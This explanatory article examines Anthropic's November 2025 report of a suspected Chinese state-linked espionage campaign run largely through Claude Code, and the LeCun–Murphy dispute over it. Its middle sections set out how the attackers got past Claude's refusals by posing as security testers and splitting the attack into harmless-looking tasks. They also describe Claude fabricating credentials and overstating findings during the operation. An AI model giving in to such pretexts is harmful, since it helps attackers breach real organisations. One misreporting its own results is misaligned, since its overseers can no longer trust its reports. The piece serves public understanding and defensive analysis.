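# Yann LeCun versus Senator Chris Murphy over Anthropic's AI cyber-espionage report (November 2025)

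## What Murphy and LeCun said, and why

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude models write and run code with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the group got into a small number of the targets.

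Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded on X on Thursday, the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. "Guys wake the f up," he wrote. "This is going to destroy us - sooner than we think", he added, unless the country made AI regulation "a national priority tomorrow". *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, gives the same wording.

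Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied within days: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that these people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* joins the sentences into one quotation and omits Murphy, which leaves it unclear whom LeCun was addressing. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* shows that he was replying to the senator. LeCun's reply does not name Anthropic, but The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* took him to mean companies like it, which is the natural reading. Press accounts of the exchange record no answer from Murphy.

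An AI agent is a model that works in a loop. It acts through a software tool, takes in the result, and chooses its next step, with only occasional human input. Anthropic based its claim of novelty on this autonomy, because people were still directing the operations in the AI-assisted hacking it had reported a few months earlier.

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it governs. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes how critics apply the idea to Anthropic. They say the company uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which forces start-ups and open-source models out of the competition.

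An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download and run. LeCun calls such models "open source". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that after releasing such a model, its developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters like open weights for much the same reason, because no single company controls who uses them. A law that made developers responsible for every later misuse of a model could therefore end open-weight releases without mentioning them, which is roughly the outcome LeCun fears.

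### Murphy's case

Murphy wanted AI regulation well before Anthropic published its report. In June 2025 he wrote in a Substack essay that "a fraud" was under way against the American public and "our pliant, gullible political leaders". Axios summarised the fraud as the AI companies' claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China.

Murphy rejected the claim's assumption that China leaves its own developers unconstrained. He said China had begun building a framework of AI rules between 2021 and 2023, covering data protection and security among other things, and had still produced a leading model, DeepSeek's. He also doubted that winning on the companies' terms would do much good. Without guardrails, he argued, they would send AI jobs to countries with cheaper labour, and the technology would destroy far more jobs than it created. If a country reached AGI (artificial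 general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) first but wrecked its own labour market on the way, he argued, it would have handed China the victory anyway.

The Chinese example is a good argument against the idea that any regulation would lose the race. It is much weaker evidence of how burdensome a particular American rule would be. Murphy calls for "government policy and intervention" to limit job losses and protect consumers in the long extracts his office released, but he does not name a law or mention cyberattacks there. Anthropic's report seems to have given him a new reason for a conclusion he already held.

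The essay also makes LeCun's charge that Murphy was "being played" slightly awkward, because Murphy had used it five months earlier to warn gullible politicians about a manipulative AI industry. He had met AI executives in Washington and on a trip to Silicon Valley in March 2025, and then wrote that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other to deploy "job-killing AGI" and that their talk of ethical AI was "whitewash".

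Murphy and LeCun differ on whether the AI industry pushes for or against regulation. Murphy had watched leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman embrace regulation in his office and then, Axios reports, back away from it once Donald Trump was president again. He sees companies as having an interest in avoiding rules, whereas LeCun's accusation makes sense only if companies want them. Anthropic may have been an exception in the industry. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had spent two years on a bill about the safety practices of large AI labs, responded to Anthropic's report by complaining that the industry, "not Anthropic", was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules.

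Murphy may still have been too credulous, because a politician can distrust a company and still accept its report uncritically. His post shows no sign that he had asked how good the evidence was. He also had a political interest in the subject. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes him predicting that the threat to jobs would be "good politics for whichever party takes more seriously" what unchecked AI could do.

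When The Stack covered LeCun's reply, it brought up an earlier claim Murphy had made about AI. In March 2023 he posted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" without anyone programming it to. "It decided to teach itself," he wrote, and then made the knowledge available to anyone who asked. Researchers objected, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told him that every sentence was incorrect. The software engineer Grady Booch asked him to inform himself better. Mitchell explained to The Daily Beast that the model had picked up chemistry because people had trained it to predict the next piece of a passage on vast amounts of text, and that it had decided nothing. Murphy later seemed to concede in another post that he might have been mistaken.

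A person with knowledge of the episode told The Daily Beast that Murphy got the mistaken claim from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that warns about the harms of technology. So he had, at least once, repeated someone else's alarming claim without checking it. That is a reason to examine his statements about AI carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether Anthropic's report was accurate.

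In the same article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made an early version of LeCun's complaint that AI firms exploit fear, but she wanted more regulation. She called for rules on data collection, automated decisions and synthetic media, and said that the companies selling AI systems, especially OpenAI, would rather have policymakers worry about doomsday scenarios.

### LeCun's case

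LeCun's reply to Murphy reused phrases he had written two years earlier. On 29 October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments that AI could destroy humanity. LeCun answered that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". DailyAI, which reproduces the posts with their dates, also quotes his prediction that if open-source AI "is regulated out of existence", a handful of companies from the American West Coast and China would control AI platforms and therefore people's "entire digital diet".

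LeCun's argument is roughly that people can build AI systems that are safe and stay under control. He had called the idea that humanity is doomed the minute somebody turns on a super-intelligent system "preposterously stupid". But he thinks frightened governments may restrict research anyway, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use. Big companies can absorb the cost of such rules, while small firms and people who publish their models openly cannot. That would leave a few closed systems, which LeCun regards as the real catastrophe because so much of what people read and learn will pass through them. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributes the demand for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely.

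LeCun objected to regulating research and development. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote on 1 November 2023, and he called it necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. His position is closer to Murphy's than their exchange on X suggests, since much of what Murphy asked for in June 2025 was consumer protection. Murphy did not specify in his November 2025 post what sort of regulation he wanted, and LeCun assumed it was the sort he himself opposes.

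LeCun's theory allows that some people who warn about AI are honest and help the lobbyists without meaning to. He told Tegmark that Tegmark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, and two days later he said Bengio was doing so "inadvertently". In 2025 he cast Murphy in the same role. Hinton told Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who was making much the same accusation as LeCun, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is decent evidence that the fear is not just a commercial invention, but it doesn't refute the claim that companies make use of the fear. That claim is hard to test by looking at who gives the warnings, because LeCun's theory counts anyone who warns about AI as a schemer if they have money at stake and as a dupe if they don't. A better test is to look at what the companies have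 asked lawmakers for.

Hassabis replied within days, in an interview with CNBC. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and he denied that DeepMind was after regulatory capture. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he sorted the risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, the misuse of general-purpose systems by "bad actors", and the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control. He wanted discussion of regulation to start well before any disaster was imminent. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a case of the misuse he had in mind. But Hassabis called misuse a question of "proliferation" and of access to the systems, and LeCun objects to restricting access. Hassabis answered the charge about motives but largely did not address the worry about open models.

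LeCun had an interest of his own, since he worked for Meta, one of the largest companies releasing open models, under the name Llama. In October 2023 he had boasted that at least one big technology company was open-sourcing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". By the time he replied to Murphy, though, he was preparing to leave. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report on 11 November, two days before Anthropic's announcement, that he planned to leave within months and found a start-up. LeCun confirmed this on 19 November and said Meta would be a partner of the new company, according to *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (Channels TV, 2025). His tie to Meta probably explains little about his view, since he was still making the argument in 2026, in a keynote transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

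In his reply to Murphy, LeCun did not explain why he found the study dubious. The best clue is a post by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, which LeCun reposted, according to IBTimes UK. Bertrand had given Anthropic's report to Claude and asked whether it contained any evidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and Claude had answered that it contained none. That objection concerns who ran the campaign and leaves open whether an AI agent did most of the work, which was the part that alarmed Murphy. LeCun may have doubted that part too, since he has long argued that large language models such as Claude will never reason and plan at a human level, but this is a guess from his general views.

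### The claims inside the two posts

Between them the posts make at least five claims, and each needs different evidence.

- The danger is real and near (Murphy). This depends on what the attackers managed to do with Claude Code and how easily others could repeat it. "Destroy us" goes a long way beyond thirty attempted intrusions, a few of them successful.
- Regulation is the remedy (Murphy). He would need a rule that makes such attacks rarer or less harmful, and the post offers none. Anthropic's announcement recommends threat sharing, better detection and stronger safeguards, and does not ask for a law.
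- The study is dubious (LeCun). Security researchers can judge this from the technical evidence, whatever anybody's motives were.
- The people behind it want regulatory capture (LeCun). This is a claim about intentions, and the relevant evidence is Anthropic's lobbying and the laws it has backed or fought. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made the same accusation against the company.
- Open models are the target (LeCun). The attackers used a closed model, one that Anthropic controls and could cut them off from, so the incident is at first sight a poor advertisement for closed AI. But Transformer noted at the time that open-weight models would sooner or later be able to run such operations too, and nobody can ban an attacker's account on a model that the attacker has downloaded.

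LeCun's reply connects the last three by arguing that the study is dubious because Anthropic wants regulatory capture, and that Anthropic wants capture in order to eliminate open models. But one of these claims could be false while another is true. Anthropic could have published an accurate report and been pleased that it helped the case for rules the company favoured. It could also have published a poorly supported one for reasons unrelated to Congress, such as haste or a wish to advertise Claude's abilities.

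## What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published a thirteen-page report and a shorter blog post. The two mostly agree, though the blog post is less precise about some numbers. Nearly everything in them comes from Anthropic's records of how certain accounts used Claude, and the company named none of the targets, so outsiders could verify little of it.

Anthropic says its threat intelligence team detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the team worked out how far the operation reached, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities.

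The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei on 26 November asking him to testify, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) is the official record of the hearing, which two subcommittees held on 17 December 2025. Graham testified that automated systems had flagged the activity and that people then investigated, within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm. Two weeks is a long time if, as Anthropic reported, Claude could find and exploit a weakness in an afternoon. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked why it had taken so long, and Graham answered that the group had put a lot of resources into concealment.

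### Targets and victims

The roughly thirty targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four and says the attackers stole sensitive information in some cases.

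Readers could easily have thought that the attackers had breached all thirty organizations. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* has the subheading "Claude Code model infiltrated 30 organizations", although the article explains that only a few attempts succeeded. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists data theft among the operations "at approximately 30 entities", which reads as though all of them lost data.

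Another common mistake was to assume that the targets were American. Graham's prepared statement described them as "foreign governments and global companies", though the companies may well include American ones. At the December hearing, Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against U.S. organizations", and no witness corrected him. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, wrote in his prepared statement of targets "across the United States". Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the group had not successfully breached the US government, and would not comment on whether the group had tried.

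Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked at the hearing whether the attackers might be "sleeping inside the program", waiting to strike again. Graham replied that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic and that the group had used Claude to attack other organisations.

### The six phases

The attackers built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that assigned tasks to several instances of Claude, collected the results and tracked progress. It connected Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

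1. People chose the targets and entered them into the framework. They also deceived Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse harmful work, about the purpose of what it was doing. Claude itself did little at this stage.
2. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, several organisations at a time, and catalogued hundreds of services. People set the task and left Claude to carry it out with almost no guidance.
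3. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it would work. It then wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
4. Once inside a network, Claude collected login details and worked out which systems they opened. People reviewed what it had found and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its likely value as intelligence. Anthropic saw the most autonomy here. A person approved the final selection of what to steal.
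6. Claude kept written records throughout, which let operators resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic describes no human decision in the record-keeping, but it has evidence suggesting that the operators later passed their access to other teams.

Some of the automation came from the attackers' own software, but it is hard to tell how much. In one paragraph, Anthropic describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks. In the next, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system that managed the transitions between phases. An agent that plans an attack is more worrying than one that carries out steps a program gives it, and Anthropic's description fits a mixture of the two.

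### How much Claude did on its own

Anthropic bases its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on the operation's speed, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. Requests arrived faster than a person could have made them. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

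This is decent evidence that nobody was directing Claude line by line. But it isn't obvious how to get a percentage from it, and Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work or how it calculated the figure.

The percentage also means different things in different sources. In the full report, it is a share of tactical work, which presumably excludes choosing the targets and building the framework. In the blog post, it is a share of "the campaign". Graham told Congress that it was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". The full report's version is the most modest claim and probably the safest to quote.

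The full report gives two examples comparing Claude's time with the operators'. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. If the short runs went with the short reviews, people accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the combined time in each example. Anthropic's overall estimate of the human share is higher, at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. Both figures can be right, since the examples leave out setup. But time is a poor measure of who was in charge, because a scan can run for hours whoever starts it, and the decision to break into a government agency may take two minutes.

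In the blog post, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" seems to mean the operation against a single target. If so, thirty complete operations would have needed 120 to 180 human decisions, and the real number was probably lower because most of the attempts failed.

Graham also estimated that one human operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. He called the estimate preliminary and did not give the calculation behind it.

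Anthropic soon corrected its blog post's figure for how fast Claude made requests at the peak of the attack. On 14 November it changed "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which matched the lower rate already in the full report. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds, perhaps more, and it still appeared in some places after the correction, including a SecurityWeek article. Anthropic's inference that human hackers couldn't match the speed still holds at the corrected rate. But that rate is ordinary for software, so it shows only that the requests were automated, not that Claude chose what to do next.

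### The limits Anthropic admitted

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the operation. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Their reviews lasted between two and twenty minutes, which is a little hard to reconcile with careful checking of every result.

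Most of the attackers' tools were ordinary open-source programs that security professionals use to test systems. The group's own development work went mainly into connecting these tools to Claude. Graham confirmed in his prepared statement that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic takes this as a reason to worry more, because less skilled groups can more easily copy a method that needs no rare tools. If Anthropic is right, the attacks were new in how little human labour they needed.

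Anthropic also admitted that it could see only activity on Claude, but it inferred that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced models from any company.

Its prediction that other attackers would adopt the method has held up better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that this way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated. They included a hacktivist using stolen access keys, criminals after money and a state espionage operator, each of whom had kept up a campaign against several victims. These cases again involved misuse of Claude, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers use other companies' models in the same way.

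### Why Anthropic releases such models

Anthropic asked why anyone should develop and release AI models if people can misuse them for attacks on this scale. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Defenders also need to find weaknesses and work through large amounts of data, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse this case. The company says it wants Claude, with strong safeguards built in, to help security professionals detect and disrupt later attacks.

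Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, rejected this reasoning. He told Fox Business that decades of evidence show that attackers have the advantage in the digital world, and that AI increases that advantage. He called it "fundamentally flawed" to deploy systems that help adversaries while hoping that the same systems will stop them.

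Coates's testimony partly supports Chaudhry. Coates cited Verizon figures showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers can begin exploiting publicly catalogued flaws on a mass scale in a median of five days. Finding flaws faster doesn't help defenders much if repairs still take a month. AI may speed up repairs too. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the same hearing about an AI agent Google had built to write fixes.

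Anthropic's answer is a good argument for giving capable models to defenders, but a weaker one for selling them to the general public unless the safeguards can distinguish attackers from defenders. In this case they did so after the group had broken into several organisations.

### The attribution to China

In the full report, Anthropic states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, ran the campaign. In the blog post, it makes the same attribution "with high confidence". Neither document contains evidence for the attribution, as Arnaud Bertrand complained in a post that LeCun reposted. On the day of publication, Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal only that it relied on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business.

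A month later, in his prepared statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham gave the grounds for linking the group to China. He cited technical evidence from the network the group had used to reach Claude and avoid detection. He also said that the targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and that the operators worked Chinese business hours, broke for lunch, and observed Chinese national holidays.

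The working hours and holidays suggest people based in China, or people imitating them, but they don't show who was paying. The choice of targets points more towards a state. The technical evidence could be the strongest of the three, but Anthropic has not published it. The November report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an intrusion, though Graham said the company had shared them with partners that included other leading AI labs.

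MITRE's entry, which draws on Anthropic's account, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". By September 2026 Anthropic was calling the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may not mean Anthropic had become less sure, because it uses "suspected" for other state-sponsored groups in the same report.

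## What security researchers disputed

Most of the security researchers who criticised Anthropic's report accepted that hackers had misused Claude, but complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account. Many also thought Anthropic had exaggerated how much the AI did on its own. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered several of these objections in an interview soon after publication and conceded quite a lot.

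### The missing evidence

Investigators who publish a report on an intrusion usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or digital fingerprints of their files. They do this because, as Toby Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an organisation that finds the same addresses or tools in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it. Anthropic's report included no indicators, so other defenders could not search for the group, and Anthropic could notify only the organisations it had identified from its records of Claude.

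Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote the next day that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit". The Stack quotes djnn's list of what such a report normally provides, including domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and advice for defenders. djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network, something Anthropic had not explained.

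Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She also asked how often people had to step in. Her requests are more relevant to the dispute than djnn's. Indicators of compromise can help to show that an intrusion happened and perhaps who was behind it, but they are weak evidence of how much of the work Claude did, for which the best evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

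Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release the indicators to the general public. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders helpless, at least for defenders with such an agreement. It doesn't help outsiders check Anthropic's account, and none of the recipients seems to have publicly vouched for it.

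Five weeks earlier, the security company Volexity had published a report that others could check. It described a China-aligned group, UTA0388, that sent emails in the names of senior researchers at invented institutions to trick people into downloading malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* says Volexity first detected the campaigns between June and August 2025. Volexity published its indicators, and on the same day OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025) relayed an entry about the campaign from an open threat feed.

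Volexity could see the emails and the malware but not the attackers' chatbot accounts, so it had to infer their use of a language model from the pace and variety of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. OpenAI could see the accounts, and its *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the company banned ChatGPT users whose activity overlapped with UTA0388's. Some of their code resembled the group's malware, and someone had reportedly used the email address behind at least one account to send phishing messages. The two companies had therefore seen different parts of the same operation, whereas for GTG-1002 only the AI company's view is public.

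The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Volexity is a security company and publishes indicators as part of its business. OpenAI, like Anthropic, shared its indicators with industry partners. But OpenAI also claimed much less. It found that the hackers had mostly saved time on routine work, whereas Anthropic announced a world first.

Some of the distrust predated the report. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had claimed in a post that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton then said he had written the post for non-experts. This episode is a good reason to want logs from Anthropic when it describes what its models can do, though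 in November 2025 the company volunteered that Claude had made things up.

Anthropic has since published some of the missing details. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches the group's behaviour to 30 techniques in MITRE's catalogue and discloses that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. djnn had asked for such a mapping, but defenders cannot use a count of techniques to search their networks for signs of the attack.

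### How much the AI did alone

Klein called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but he also described a good deal of human work. People had to build the framework that ran Claude, which he called "the hardest part of this entire system". After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button, but Claude waited for a person to review its list of findings before it tried to break in. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic because it needed an operator. He also gave the ten-person team estimate that his colleague Logan Graham later repeated to Congress.

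His account fits the approval steps in Anthropic's report, but it fits less well with Anthropic's statement that the framework "autonomously progressed" from reconnaissance to data theft. That statement would mislead a reader who forgot the approvals. In The Verge Today, the human operator's part includes remarks such as "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?", and an operator needs some expertise to know when to ask that.

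The House Committee on Homeland Security also described the attack inconsistently. Its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous" in the headline but "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company" in the text. The second description drops the qualification and wrongly presents Anthropic as the victim.

The dispute over "80 to 90 per cent" is largely about what to count. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the person's share of the time could have been anywhere from about 1 per cent (a two-minute review after a four-hour run) to about 14 per cent (a ten-minute review after a one-hour run). The database example gives the same range.

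Neither example includes the time spent building the framework. Anthropic has not said how long that took, so the building times in the table below are invented. The other figures come from adding the midpoints of Anthropic's two examples, as if together they were the whole job for one target. This gives 6.5 hours for Claude and 18.5 minutes for a person.

| Hours spent building the framework | Human share of time, 30 targets | Human share of time, 300 targets |
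|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | 20% | 6% |
| 160 | 46% | 11% |

With thirty targets, four weeks of one engineer's time is enough to bring the human share close to half. On these assumptions the real human share would be higher, since most of the attacks failed before Claude would have reached the database. But the attackers only have to build the framework once, so Anthropic's percentage could overstate the AI's share of this campaign and be about right for a later one that reused the same software.

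Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Klein's rough estimate that one operator replaced a team of ten would mean Claude did about 90 per cent of the labour, which matches Anthropic's figure. But people did nearly all the work of choosing the targets, authorising the break-ins and deciding what to steal.

Academics who spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were mostly sceptical of the high figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought it closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible but probably overstated. He thought the errors and the low success rate were believable. Neither had access to the logs, so both were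 judging what was likely.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude would have cooperated at all. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models give these attackers what they want "90% of the time". He seems to have read Anthropic's figure as a success rate, but it measures how much of the work Claude did.

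Claude's cooperation also has a fairly ordinary explanation. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and their framework split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude Code refused when Murray asked it outright for a hacking program, but he notes that people have been using role-play to get round such refusals since the first days of ChatGPT. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

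### Whether the attack was new

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic and Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agree that the techniques were off-the-shelf. Wilkes told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary", but it scared him that the AI had largely run the attack sequence itself.

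Mitrokotsa replied, in effect, that hackers could get similar efficiency from existing frameworks and scripts. This is probably the best technical objection to the claim of novelty, because state-backed groups have automated their work for years. But a script can only handle what its author anticipated. In Anthropic's break-in example, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make the victim's server send requests on their behalf, researched ways to exploit it, and wrote code for that target. If Claude did this reliably against many systems, it did something ordinary scripts do not. Anthropic published neither the code nor the number of failed attempts, so Easterly's question about which tasks AI had truly accelerated is still open.

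Murray suggested that Claude's unreliability might explain why only a few of the thirty attacks succeeded, but nobody has said how many a human team would have managed against the same targets. A low success rate also matters less to attackers if each attempt takes few resources. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale. She asked CyberScoop whether that was enough to make hackers prefer language models, with all their limitations, to other kinds of automation.

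Daniel Card, a security professional who was tired of the whole subject, complained that most organisations can't get people to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers wreck these organisations with simple scripts. He is right that attackers don't need AI for this, but such poor defences would also make a cheap, fast and mediocre AI attacker dangerous.

### Whether China was behind it

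The day after Anthropic's announcement, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a republished New York Times article, also reports his statement that China opposes hacking. A government would deny such an operation whether or not it had run it, so the denial is weak evidence about who was responsible.

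Klein gave CyberScoop most of the grounds that Graham later presented to Congress, including the working hours, a Chinese holiday and the choice of targets, which Klein said closely matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that he could not disclose everything Anthropic knew.

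Other security companies keep their own records of Chinese groups and could use them to check the overlap if they knew which addresses and earlier groups Anthropic meant, but Klein named neither.

Saade was puzzled that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could run a private model that no American company was monitoring. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington what they could do. The security researcher known as The Grugq jokingly asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race.

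Saade's theory is hard to reconcile with Graham's testimony that the group put a lot of resources into concealment. There is also plenty of evidence that Chinese hackers use American models for everyday work. The UTA0388 operators used ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI they were looking into using DeepSeek's model to automate more of their work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Chinese hackers were using its AI against telecommunications providers in Vietnam. The simplest explanation is that the attackers thought Claude Code was the best tool for the job and hoped not to get caught.

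### Evidence since November 2025

No victim, government or security company seems to have published an independent account of the GTG-1002 campaign by December 2026. MITRE's catalogue entry only summarizes Anthropic's account. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the campaign as established fact, relying on Anthropic's account and commentary about it.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found more evidence than a year earlier that attackers were using AI in real operations. It attributes the increase to security analyses by AI companies. Its summary says only that attackers use AI tools "to assist", which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's about GTG-1002.

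Government tests provide evidence that does not rely on AI companies' accounts of their users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65, although the models were fairly easy to detect.

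In July, British and American government testers tried several models on a simulated network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, finished six or seven times in ten, and that the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished once. So a long attack with little human help is within reach of the 2026 models. The tests don't show what Claude did in September 2025, when models were weaker and the targets were real.

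In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic responded to the complaint about indicators by publishing them for several campaigns. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded the report, though it gave no overall figures for misuse. The report also described a Russian espionage group that had used Claude to automate phishing, steal mailboxes and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Microsoft had also investigated the group and had described its attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July. GTG-1002 lacks this kind of cross-check, although Microsoft corroborated only the hacking, and the account of Claude's role still comes from Anthropic.

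Other cases in the report resemble GTG-1002 more closely. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and used a lead agent to assign tasks to many others working in parallel. These cases make it considerably more believable that hackers could have used Claude as Anthropic described in 2025, but they don't show who GTG-1002 was or how much of its work Claude did.

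Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) said that humans often act as overseers in such attacks. Anthropic added that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It also said that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

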